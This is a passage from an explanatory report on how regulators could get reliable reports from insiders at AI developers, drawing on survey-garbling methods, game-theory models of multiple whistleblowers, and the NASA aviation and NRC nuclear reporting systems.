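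### Complaints first, then enforcement

If fear is keeping insiders quiet, promising tougher action on every report will discourage them further. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise the regulator to first lower the ratio between the two inspection rates until reports arrive. It should then increase both rates in proportion, for example from 40% and 10% to 80% and 20%.

Keeping the ratio constant also makes complaints easier to interpret. Silencing an insider is then as hard for the developer as before, so if complaints change, conduct must have changed. Suppose a regulator supervises 100 companies, doubles both rates, and sees the number of companies with complaints fall from 30 to 18. In the model, at least 12 companies have stopped misbehaving, even if some insiders make false accusations. The regulator doesn't have to verify any reports to conclude this.

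If the ratio changes as well, a fall in complaints can be badly misleading. The 2014 version constructs a case in which complaints fall from 70% of companies to 30% while misconduct rises from zero to 30%. At most of the companies, a malicious insider stopped accusing an honest employer. At the others, inspections cost even honest companies so much that more inspections removed the advantage of behaving well.

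An AI regulator could not easily use the method for measurement, because it needs many companies and there are few large AI developers. It also takes time, because doubling both rates leaves complaints unchanged until developers adjust their conduct or their threats. Even without the statistics, a regulator shouldn't take silence as good news until it has given insiders some protection from exposure.

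### Randomised response and forced answers

A regulator can also add the randomness when it collects the answers. Suppose it regularly surveys a developer's staff on whether the company has skipped a required safety test. If someone chooses "yes", the computer has an 80% chance of recording "yes". If they choose "no", it has a 20% chance of recording "yes". Inspectors see only the recorded answer. No file contains the person's choice, so nobody can leak it.

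The regulator can still estimate what share of people chose "yes". If 26% of recorded answers are "yes", the estimate is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%.

The idea comes from randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive subjects. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) describes a version in which a chance device, visible only to the respondent, picks either the statement "I have used illegal drugs yesterday" or its opposite. The respondent answers "yes" or "no", and the interviewer doesn't know which statement the answer refers to. In a later variant, respondents roll a die and must say "yes" if certain numbers come up, whatever the truth.

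Both versions depend on people following instructions. A worried employee whose die roll calls for a "yes" can still answer "no". If every worried employee does this, only people who mean "yes" will say it, and their answers will expose them. Under what Chassang and his co-authors call hard garbling, the computer records every "yes" as given and itself changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes".

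Suppose 50 people answer, the computer forces 20% of answers to "yes", and 14 of the recorded answers (28%) are "yes". After correcting for the forced answers, the estimated true share is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%. Anyone who obtained the records could not tell which "yes" answers were genuine, since only 36% of them would be. But a recorded "no" is always genuine, so the records would still narrow an employer's search from 50 people to 14.

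The estimate is too imprecise to be useful for a small team. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anything from zero to about 26%.

Some of this error comes from treating the 50 people as a sample of a larger workforce. If they are the whole team, the randomness of the forced answers alone gives a standard error of 6.7 points, because the computer might force 6 answers one time and 14 the next. Forcing exactly 10 answers lowers the standard error to 2.1 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is how many of those 10 people would have said "yes" anyway.

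The improvement matters most when few people know something. Suppose all 500 employees of a developer answer, and only the four who know about the failed test say "yes". With independent draws, the number of recorded "yes" answers typically varies by about 9 between surveys, enough to hide four genuine ones. With exactly 100 forced "yes" answers, the expected total is about 103, and any total above 100 proves that at least one employee said "yes" without being forced to.

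An employer who saw the total would have the same proof, though. Fixing the number of forced answers makes the result more precise but protects sources less, so a regulator that did this would have to keep the totals secret as well as the individual answers.

### What happens when people use these methods

*Eliciting Private Information with Noise* reports a laboratory test of Warner's randomised response method. Each respondent belonged to one of two types, one of which was stigmatised. Respondents lost more money the more strongly the interviewer believed they were the stigmatised type, but they also earned something for answering truthfully. Randomised response made stigmatised respondents significantly more truthful than direct questions did, but the interviewer learned less from the answers.

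Randomised response can make an interviewer's guesses less accurate even when it makes people more honest, because the noise can cause more errors than the honesty prevents. Suppose half of a group has something to hide, and 60% of those people admit it when asked directly. If the interviewer believes every answer, they will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose that under randomised response everyone tells the truth, but each person has a 30% chance of responding to the opposite statement. The interviewer's best guess is then right only 70% of the time.

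Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared direct questions, randomised response and hard garbling in laboratory games where informants feared retaliation. They expected randomised response to do no better than direct questions, for the reason given above, and hard garbling to do better than both. Hard garbling outperformed direct questions, as expected, but randomised response worked much better than predicted. A small but persistent number of false accusations biased their estimates of how well each method worked.

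In further experiments, subjects could learn from how others had behaved, and their behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that randomised response is unsuitable for regular use inside organisations. It might still work for a single survey, before employees learn that they can ignore the die. The 2024 journal version kept these main findings.

The best field evidence comes from Bangladesh, where Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*) surveyed by phone 2,245 workers at two plants of one large clothing manufacturer. They asked each worker whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The fieldwork took place between September and November 2021, according to the trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*.

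The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questions or to hard garbling with a forced rate of 20%. Interviewers told workers in the hard-garbling group that the system would record at least one answer in five as "yes", so that nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. Some workers in both groups had a friendly conversation with the interviewer first, and some were not asked to name their team or supervisor.

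| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questions | Estimated under hard garbling | Increase due to hard garbling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 4.5 |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% | 4.4 |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% | 4.8 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that also accounts for the other changes to the survey, so it differs slightly from the gap between the first two columns. All three increases are statistically significant. Friendly conversation and leaving out the team's name had no clear effect on their own, although there were signs that they strengthened the effect of garbling on reports of threats. This suggests that a regulator would gain more from giving insiders a reason to feel safe than from being friendly.

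Garbling may simply have confused people, who had 6.7 years of schooling on average. About 9% of the hard-garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of these workers as answering "no", the increases fell to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant. They also asked everyone directly about a different complaint, whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, so the explanation of garbling probably hadn't just made people more trusting in general.

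The researchers could not check whether the extra reports were true. They assumed that stigma would stop anyone from falsely claiming to be a victim. That assumption is weaker for AI staff, who would face no such stigma and might want an investigation for other reasons. The trial also covered only one employer, whose senior managers had asked for the research. Boudreau (2026) registered a larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, to compare higher and lower forced rates among 5,377 workers in three to five factories.

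Garbled surveys suit yes-or-no questions that many people can answer, but not the typical report from an AI developer, in which one person describes a particular test and where to find the results. A computer can force a "yes", but it can't generate a plausible account of a failed evaluation. For detailed reports, the regulator has to rely on random inspections and on careful handling of what the insider sends.

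### What technology can and cannot hide

An encrypted two-way inbox, such as the AI Office's, hides the content of messages from anyone watching the network, but not what happens before the source sends a message or after officials act on it.

The employer controls most of the identifying evidence created before a report is made. Its systems may log who opened the test results, who copied them and when. If four people had access but only one opened the file in the week before the report, encryption won't hide the source. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that printers may also leave identifying watermarks on paper and keep copies of what they print. A company can also give each reader a slightly different version of a document and see which one surfaces.

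Metadata, the record of who communicated with whom and when, can reveal as much as content. Signal encrypts messages, but Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues warn that using it may draw attention to someone who is the only Signal user among six people with access to a document. Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, has the same weakness, since anyone monitoring an office network may notice its use. The researchers also tested SecureDrop, which runs over Tor and lets sources send documents to journalists, and thought a novice would struggle to install the browser, find the right address and store the passphrase safely. They criticised news organisations' advice pages for not helping sources work out how many other people could have leaked the same thing.

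An insider can avoid some of these traces by using a personal device away from work and by describing a document instead of copying it. The regulator can then demand the document from the developer, and that copy carries no trace of the insider. This works well with random inspections, because a demand for all of the developer's test records doesn't reveal which record the regulator wanted.

Officials can still give the source away later. In the model that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues built for leaks to the press, one risk to the source arises when the reporter checks the facts with the boss. A regulator creates a similar risk when it puts an allegation to a developer. If an official repeats the insider's wording, or asks about a detail that only one person knew, the developer may recognise the source. Every answer the insider gives to a follow-up question adds such details. Before using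 one, the official could ask the insider through the inbox how many other people know it. If few do, the official could leave it out or find it in the developer's records.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues set out to find a better technical solution but concluded that the main obstacles are often institutional. A source identified by their employer needs a regulator that is willing and able to protect them, which software does not provide.

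### Cost, fairness and trust

Random inspections burden companies that have done nothing wrong, and an official who demands records because a computer picked the company has no suspicion to cite. Where the law requires grounds for an investigation, the regulator may be unable to inspect at random unless legislators authorise routine inspections. Publishing the selection rule and applying it to every developer would partly answer the due process complaint. Keeping inspections small would also help, because a request for test records burdens an honest developer far less than a visit by a team of investigators, and in the model honest companies have less reason to stay honest when inspections hurt them.

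Deliberately ignoring some reports is harder to defend. If a regulator left one report in five unexamined and one of those concerned a model that later caused a disaster, nobody would accept the mathematics as an excuse. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that governments may want to avoid this, and suggest investigating every report and adjusting only the rate of other inspections. In the example above, this would raise the inspection rate for cases without a report from 20% to 25%, and the total number of inspections from 260 to 325. For serious AI risks, the extra inspections look worthwhile.

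Random inspections also take time to provide cover, and there may not be enough time when a danger is imminent. If an insider reports that a model is about to gain access to a power grid, the regulator should act at once, even though the developer may guess who reported it. The regulator could at least warn the insider first, so that they can find a lawyer and secure their own records.

Finally, insiders have to trust the randomisation. Respondents who roll a die can see that chance decided the answer, but with hard garbling they must trust that the computer treats their answers as promised. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may work better where people have no reason to trust the organisation running the survey. Their trial shows that the promise can fail without bad intent. One interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and they had to discard all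 101 of that person's interviews. A respected university institute conducted the calls, not the employer. An AI regulator could likewise have an independent body run the survey and the draw for inspections, but staff would then have to trust that body not to tell the developer who said "yes".

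## What changes when several insiders can report?

A second report can make a regulator fairly sure of something it previously thought about as likely as not, but only if the second insider has separate grounds for making it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer skipped a required safety test, and that an insider is ten times as likely to report this if it happened as if it didn't. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by ten. One report brings them to 10 to 9, a probability of 53%, and a second brings them to 100 to 9, or 92%. If the second insider is only repeating what the first said, the probability stays at 53%.

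Many real pairs of reports fall in between. Suppose two engineers rely on the same dashboard, which sometimes loses test records. Once one of them has reported, the other also reports 90% of the time if the developer skipped the test and 60% of the time if it didn't. The second report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability that the developer skipped the test from 53% to 62.5%. Officials should therefore ask each insider how they know before counting the reports. Anonymity makes this harder, because one person could have sent both.

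Silence can also be evidence. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% probability that a test was skipped. Exactly two people would know, and each independently reports 50% of the time if it was skipped and 5% of the time if it wasn't. A report from one of them raises the probability to 53%, and the other's silence lowers it to 37%. But if fear would keep the second person quiet in either case, their silence isn't evidence, and the regulator should stay at 53%.

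### Experts who want different things

This arithmetic assumes that officials know how often insiders report truthfully and falsely. In the model of a single biased employee, exaggeration can limit what a regulator learns about how severe a danger is. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan added a second expert, who speaks after the first, and assumed that both know the truth exactly. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker learns no more from both than from the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a further round of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

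A regulator that has heard from a cautious safety researcher might therefore learn more from a product manager with unvested shares than from another cautious researcher. But the result concerns exaggeration, not honest error, and a second cautious researcher could still notice that the first had misread a test.

Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased experts can reveal everything they know if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a regulator must decide how tightly to restrict a model's hacking abilities and its knowledge of biological weapons. One engineer wants tighter limits on hacking than the regulator would choose, but agrees with the regulator about biology. A second engineer agrees with the regulator about hacking but disagrees about biology. If the regulator asks each engineer only about the subject on which that engineer shares its view, neither has a reason to lie.

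The biases need not line up this neatly, but they must point in different directions, and the regulator must know those directions. If both engineers want the two limits tightened by the same extra amount, they are credible only about how much the two dangers differ, like the employee asked to rank dangers, so the regulator would never learn how severe the dangers are overall. The engineer with no stake in a question may also know less about it. Battaglini's model avoids this problem by assuming that both experts know everything.

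Vespa and Wilson tested communication of this kind in the laboratory in *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2016). Senders revealed everything they knew in some settings but usually only part of it, and they exaggerated much as senders do in one-sender games. Regulators can expect to gain from consulting insiders with different interests, but probably less than the theory allows.

### Waiting for a colleague

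If a regulator acts only when it has two reports, the first insider to report takes the personal risk of doing so and may achieve nothing, because a second may never come forward. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) analyses this problem for accusations of sexual misconduct that leave no physical evidence. In its model, an accused person may have a second accuser, and each accuser can speak at once or wait to see whether the other does. True victims and people with a grudge stand to gain and lose the same from accusing. They differ only in how likely they think it is that someone else can back them up. True victims think it more likely, because offenders often repeat their offences.

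An accuser who waits avoids making a futile report, but one who speaks at once encourages any other accuser to follow. That encouragement matters more to someone who thinks another accuser probably exists. True victims are more likely to think so, and they therefore speak promptly more often than false accusers do, which makes prompt accusations more credible than late ones.

A draft of the paper, Lee and Suen (2018), gives a numerical example. In each of two periods, a guilty person has a 30% chance of creating a victim, and an innocent person has a 10% chance of meeting a false accuser. The authorities act only if they receive two reports. In equilibrium, only 22% of true victims and 8% of false accusers report immediately. The table applies the draft's results to a case where the prior chance of guilt is 10%.

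| Reports | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| One prompt report | 44% |
| One prompt report, then a late one | 69% |
| Two prompt reports | 73% |

A late report is slightly less convincing than a prompt one, but it still adds a lot. An engineer may also report late for reasons the model leaves out, such as not having known the channel existed.

More than three-quarters of true victims in this example wait, and if both wait, the authorities hear nothing. Acting on a single report would not entirely solve the problem, because each victim could then leave the reporting to the other. Lee and Suen find that true victims would then report promptly less often than false accusers, since true victims are more confident that somebody else will report.

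### Why colleagues stay silent after a report

Even after someone has made a report, colleagues may refuse to confirm it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service, where public inquiries have repeatedly found that hospitals ignored warnings from staff. In the model, each colleague must decide whether to support a report before seeing what the others do, and hospital managers accept the report only if a large enough share of colleagues support it.

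A colleague who gives evidence faces three costs. Testifying takes trouble (k). It invites scrutiny of the colleague's own work (f). And if managers reject the report, its supporters end up worse off than people who kept quiet (d). Let s be the share of colleagues whose support managers require. A colleague who is just undecided regards every level of support from the others as equally likely, so they put the chance of success at 1 − s. If the benefit of supporting a successful report equals the severity of the problem, colleagues support only reports of problems at least as severe as

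k + f + d × s/(1 − s).

With invented values of k = 1, f = 2 and d = 3, the threshold is 6 if managers need half of the colleagues and 9 if they need two-thirds. An amnesty that removes the scrutiny of witnesses' own work lowers the threshold of 6 to 4. Protecting the original whistleblower doesn't change it, because k, f and d don't apply to that person. Ercole concludes that ordinary whistleblower laws can produce more reports without producing more accepted ones.

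Insiders at an AI developer could plausibly have the same fear. An engineer who confirms that a safeguard was weak may have helped build it, and an evaluator who confirms that a test was rushed may have approved it. A regulator could promise not to penalise witnesses for their own part, as competition authorities do for the first cartel member to confess, but it could not stop the employer from blaming them. The regulator could also choose not to require colleagues to back up a report. If one well-documented report is enough, s is close to zero and the threshold in the example falls to 3.

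Ercole also describes how poor records can make later reports harder to believe. Suppose officials think it equally likely that 80% or only 30% of the reports from a workplace are sound, and believe that their predecessors investigated half of the reports they received. Three old files marked "unsubstantiated" would lower the probability of the 80% figure from 50% to 26%, even if nobody had investigated any of the three. A file should therefore record whether anyone investigated the report.

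This is theory, and Ercole calls the application to the NHS "a plausibility argument rather than a measurement". Nobody has estimated the costs in the formula, and the inquiries that fit the model would also fit simpler explanations, such as managers who dislike bad news.

### When severe punishment makes accusations worthless

So far, the wrongdoer has not reacted to the witnesses. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, study a manager who chooses how many offences to commit, knowing that each has a different witness. They find that a very severe punishment can make accusations almost uninformative if the judge pools them, meaning that the judge asks only whether the manager has committed at least one offence. With two witnesses, the argument runs as follows:

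1. When punishment is severe enough, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse the manager. If one accusation were enough, the manager would not dare to offend, and the judge would then have no reason to believe an accusation.
2. The manager can safely face one accuser but not two, so commits at most one offence.
3. A witness who saw an offence infers that the other witness probably saw nothing. They expect to stand alone and suffer retaliation, so they hesitate.
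4. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one did. If they have a grudge, this is a relatively safe time to make a false accusation.

True accusations become rarer and false ones more common until the two are almost equally likely. Accusations then reveal almost nothing, so a judge who requires 90% certainty can reach it only if guilt was already about 90% likely. In the model's equilibrium, the manager therefore offends about 90% of the time, despite the severe punishment. Adding witnesses makes this worse, since the judge then requires all of them to agree.

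Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each allegation separately. Each accusation then adds the same amount to the chance of conviction, so the manager gains nothing from stopping at one offence and witnesses don't need each other's support. They also consider milder punishments, which can make a single accusation credible but lead those who do offend to commit more offences. Giving each manager fewer subordinates would mean fewer witnesses have to coordinate. Rewarding someone who accuses alone would offset the retaliation, but it would cost public money and give the manager and witnesses a reason to collude.

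Separate treatment is not always best. In a later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), accusers suffer some harm even if they win, and the judge must limit the share of convictions that are wrongful. The best rule depends on that limit and on how common false accusers are. At one moderate level of truthfulness, if half of convictions may be wrongful, managers commit about 0.3 offences each when accusations count separately, compared with 0.5 when the judge requires both. If only a tenth may be wrongful, requiring both is better. A regulator deciding whether to request a test log can accept many more mistakes than one deciding on a fine, so it has a stronger case for following up each allegation separately.

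The model depends on several assumptions that may not hold at an AI developer. It assumes that the punishment is large compared with the gain from offending, but releasing an AI model a month early could be worth more than a fine of $1 million. It also assumes that witnesses have no documents. Most importantly, it assumes that each offence has its own witness, whereas four evaluators who know about one failed test all saw the same thing. Each of them can expect that the others could confirm it, but someone inventing a failed test can't expect that. This is much closer to Lee and Suen's assumption. Pei and Strulovici's result applies better to a developer that could cut corners in several separate teams but does so in only one, hoping that a lone complaint will look like a grudge.

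### Escrows that wait for a match

An information escrow holds a report until a set number of people have made matching ones, then releases them together. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that eight American universities had adopted by 2017, releases reports once two students name the same person. Nobody has to go first, so people no longer have a reason to wait. But Lee told the American Economic Association that sealing an allegation kills the "encouragement effect", in which one person's report encourages others to come forward. False accusers also lose their reason to wait, so two matching reports become less convincing.

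The effect is large in Lee and Suen's numerical example. The figures below follow from the draft's equilibrium rates, assuming 10,000 cases with the accused guilty in 1,000 of them.

| | True pairs of reports | False pairs of reports | Share of pairs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reporting | About 36 | About 14 | 71% |
| Escrow | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The escrow produces two and a half times as many true pairs and more than six times as many false ones. A regulator that can easily check a claim should prefer the escrow. But if officials must be 60% sure before acting, they will ignore its pairs, and insiders will have no reason to use it. In an intermediate version of their paper, Pei and Strulovici (2020) similarly warn that such a system could replace missed offences with false accusations. They also cite Keith Hiatt of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, who feared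 that the system would entrench the belief that a woman needs corroboration.

An escrow also works badly when few people know about a problem. Suppose four people know of a failed test and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. A regulator that accepts single reports has a 76% chance of hearing about it, but an escrow that needs two has only a 35% chance of releasing anything. Even if people felt so much safer using the escrow that each had a 50% chance of reporting, the chance of a release would be 69%. An escrow seems better suited to vague worries that many people share, and it should let anyone release their report alone if the danger becomes urgent.

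If other insiders stay silent, reports would sit unmatched for months, so the operator should publish how many unmatched reports it holds and how old they are. Two colleagues could collude by filing matching false reports. Identical wording or reports filed minutes apart would be grounds for suspicion, but honest colleagues who had talked might file the same way, so officials would have to question them separately. An employer could coach staff to take every concern to a manager first, and a sudden fall in new filings from one company might be a sign of this. An employer could also have a loyal employee file a decoy report to learn whether anyone else had reported the same test, so the escrow should not tell its users about a match until the regulator has decided what to do. Officials might also spot a decoy because its author has no details to add when asked.

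### Interviewing everyone

If a regulator approaches the insiders itself, none of them has to go first. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. They note that these two are simple, have precedents and, unlike monitoring devices attached to chips, need no new technology. But they consider it unclear how effective either would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

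A domestic regulator could use the same idea by routinely interviewing everyone who worked on a model's safety tests. Because the interviews were routine, they wouldn't suggest that anyone had complained, and an employee who said something useful would be one of perhaps 30 people who had spoken to officials that week. Someone who would never send a report might still answer a direct question. The interviews would be confidential, and officials would follow up with the same routine records requests that give cover to people who send reports.

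Large conspiracies are harder to maintain. If each participant independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a false story, the chance that everyone does so is 66% in a team of four but only 35% in a team of ten. Coaching reduces this effect by giving everyone the same story and the same reasons to keep to it.

Coached answers may match on the main point, often word for word, but differ on details that nobody rehearsed. Agreement alone doesn't prove coaching, because honest witnesses also agree. Officials could ask when the test ran, who decided to stop it and what the team did next, then compare the answers with each other and with the logs. They should choose interviewees from access records, since an employer that draws up the list can leave out a key witness, and interview them on the same day without the company's lawyers.

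If colleagues were staying silent, several of them would say they cannot remember a test that the logs record them running. If several then remember it after the regulator promises not to penalise witnesses for their own part in what happened, they had probably kept quiet for fear of incriminating themselves. Colleagues can also collude by complaining about the reporter. Ercole argues that an organised campaign of complaints is evidence for the original report, because people rarely go to such trouble over a false one, and that the campaign needs its own prompt investigation.

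Interviews take a lot of officials' time. Two officials who spend an hour with each of 50 employees use 100 hours between them before they have checked anything. The regulator also needs skilled questioners who understand AI testing and a legal power to interview employees, since the developer can refuse without one.

### Asking everyone regularly

Periodic surveys cost much less per person, can reach the whole workforce, and often reveal more than formal complaints do. Pei and Strulovici cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of women and 8.7% of men in US federal employment had experienced at least one of 12 kinds of sexual harassment, while only a small fraction of these experiences led to charges. Some of the gap may exist because surveys let people describe experiences they wouldn't consider serious enough for a complaint.

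A survey is useful for detecting changes in a team, such as a rise in the share of staff who say managers shortened a test. Like the garbled surveys described earlier, it gives few details of what happened, but its results could help a regulator decide whom to interview.

A survey can miss problems if frightened staff don't answer it, so officials should compare response rates between teams. If one team's rate falls after a colleague is dismissed, that is a warning sign even if every completed form is positive. Colleagues who oppose a project could also agree to report problems that don't exist. This might show up as a group of identical answers that arrive together and contradict the test records.

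An employer could remind staff before each survey that bad results would hurt the value of their shares. Officials could vary the dates to make this harder. They could also include a question whose answer they already know from records, such as whether the team finished a certain test before release, and see how many people answer it truthfully. They could ask former staff the same questions. If former staff describe much worse conditions than current staff from the same team and period, either those who left were unhappier to begin with or those who stayed do not feel free to answer honestly.

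## What do aviation and nuclear reporting systems show?

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States send NASA about 100,000 safety reports a year, including reports of their own mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, receives fewer than 300 allegations a year. NASA can't punish anyone or order a repair, while the NRC can do both. Each system has exposed hazards, but neither agency has shown how many accidents its system prevented. Staff at AI developers are more like nuclear workers than aviation workers, because they have more to fear from their employer than from the regulator.

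### Why the aviation regulator gave up its inbox

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

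The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme on 30 April 1975 and at first asked people to report to it directly. Pilots who reported their own mistakes would have been telling the agency that could suspend their licences. By August the FAA had agreed that NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, would receive the reports instead. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". This explanation doesn't measure how many pilots had stayed silent because of the FAA.

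### From report to alert

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Its procedure, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe it, is as follows:

1. Anyone involved in aviation can send a report online or by post. The top of the form, called the identification strip, carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
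3. If they find a hazard that someone should fix, they remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation with the authority to act, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. They combine reports of the same event and select some for closer study. They may phone the sender with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the sender, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. The selected reports enter a public database without names.

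In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while waiting) near a navigation beacon called Gipper. An FAA office found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, and said the charts should be corrected by 5 October. That year, Los Angeles airport also agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

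NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. From 2014 to 2023 it issued about one alert for every 600 reports. A low ratio is to be expected, because many reports describe mistakes that require no repair. But staffing also limits what NASA can do with the reports. When Linda Connell was the system's director, she told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that about ten part-time experts reviewed the reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

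### Immunity for honest mistakes

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and not to use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, to punish people. It can still learn of a violation in another way, such as from a controller. The person can then show the returned strip as proof that they reported the event. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency may still record a violation, but will not impose a fine or suspension if:

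- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot crosses a runway without permission on Monday and a controller tells the FAA. If the pilot sends NASA a report by Thursday and meets the other conditions, they keep their licence. This protection gives pilots a reason to report even if they doubt that anyone will fix the problem, which helps to explain why so many people file reports.

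The protection for people who report is limited. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor "inadvertent", so the waiver did not apply. NASA also passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing names. The FAA said in 2021 that the confidentiality of ordinary reports had never been breached under NASA's management.

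### How the NRC handles an allegation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives allegations itself and defines an allegation as an unproven claim of something improper or inadequate in an activity it regulates. The claim need not describe a possible violation, according to Hawkins (2025), an allegation coordinator at the agency. A nuclear worker can therefore raise a concern without first working out whether anyone has broken a rule, whereas many AI staff in California must work that out first.

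Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), any NRC employee who hears an allegation should pass it to a coordinator within five days. The coordinator convenes an Allegation Review Board, a group of staff and managers who judge how serious the concern is and decide what to do. They can order an inspection, ask the plant for information, refer the matter to another agency or send it to the NRC's investigators. Unless the danger is urgent, staff do not test the claim or discuss it with the plant until the board has met.

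According to NRC guidance, a person who reports a concern normally receives an acknowledgement within 30 days and later a letter explaining what the agency concluded. They can then point out anything officials missed. An anonymous caller can get updates by calling back and giving an agreed code phrase or a detail that only the original caller would know.

The NRC prefers to know who is reporting, but it shares the name only with staff who need it and will neither confirm nor deny to a plant that someone made an allegation. Inspectors deal with the problem without mentioning that anyone reported it. Because the NRC has inspectors based at the plants, its managers can tell them about an open allegation without naming the source, and the inspectors can look into it alongside their usual work. This gives the source some of the cover that random inspections would give a source at an AI developer.

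The NRC can reveal the name of someone who reports a concern if there is an urgent danger, a court orders it, Congress requests it, or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing requires it. If someone alleges retaliation, the NRC always identifies that person to the employer, because it could not investigate otherwise. It may also consider a subpoena if a person it can identify refuses to give necessary information. NASA has no comparable way to force a pilot to say more.

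### How many allegations prove right

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Most contained one to three concerns. Officials substantiated 18% of reactor concerns in 2024, compared with an average of 22% over five years. For companies that handle radioactive materials, including fuel factories, the figures were 39% and 47%, and some of the 2024 concerns were still open.

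These figures don't measure the accuracy of insiders alone, because members of the public also send allegations and companies themselves reported 48% of the concerns about wilful violations in 2024. Some claims that officials could not confirm may also be true.

The reactor figures are below the 25% threshold at which the regulator in the earlier safe-or-dangerous example would investigate. The NRC can still consider every concern because the board decides how much work each one deserves, and some need only a technical review. Full investigations are less common. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that the agency's investigators opened 90 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, some of which began with the NRC's own staff.

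### Looking for fear at a plant

The NRC also uses allegations to detect "chilled" workplaces, where people are afraid to speak. Each year it counts the allegations from current and former workers, contractors and anonymous sources at every reactor site, then looks more closely at sites with unusually many. The median site had three allegations in 2024. The threshold for a review was seven at sites with one reactor, ten at sites with two and 14 at sites with three. Sites with more reactors had higher thresholds because larger workforces normally produce more allegations.

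Two sites passed the threshold. At Saint Lucie in Florida, the number rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments, who said they felt free to raise concerns. A separate team then interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a safety concern to their superiors because of the climate senior managers' behaviour had created. The NRC would have missed this if it had stopped at the first 12 interviews.

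At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the climate for raising concerns adequate. A rise in allegations is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that staff are afraid to speak up.

The NRC confirmed the climate of fear at Saint Lucie but substantiated none of the retaliation complaints there. A third of the people who complained chose not to pursue their complaints. Staff can be afraid even when nobody can prove that the employer punished anyone for speaking, so a regulator that looks only at retaliation cases could miss this fear.

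When the NRC finds a chilled workplace that needs correcting, it typically sends the company a public warning called a chilling effect letter. It sent none in 2024. Instead, it followed up at Saint Lucie with further inspections, and in March 2025 inspectors interviewed 29 people and found no new problems. According to the NRC, allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. Managers may have improved, or staff may have stopped going to the regulator, though the interviews support the first explanation.

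### Sending concerns back to the employer

Critics have questioned the NRC's handling of whistleblowers for decades. In 1993, after doubts about its efforts against retaliation, the NRC set up a team to reassess how it protected whistleblowers. A later dispute concerned security guards who slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, an insider had advised the NRC to make a surprise inspection, but it did not.

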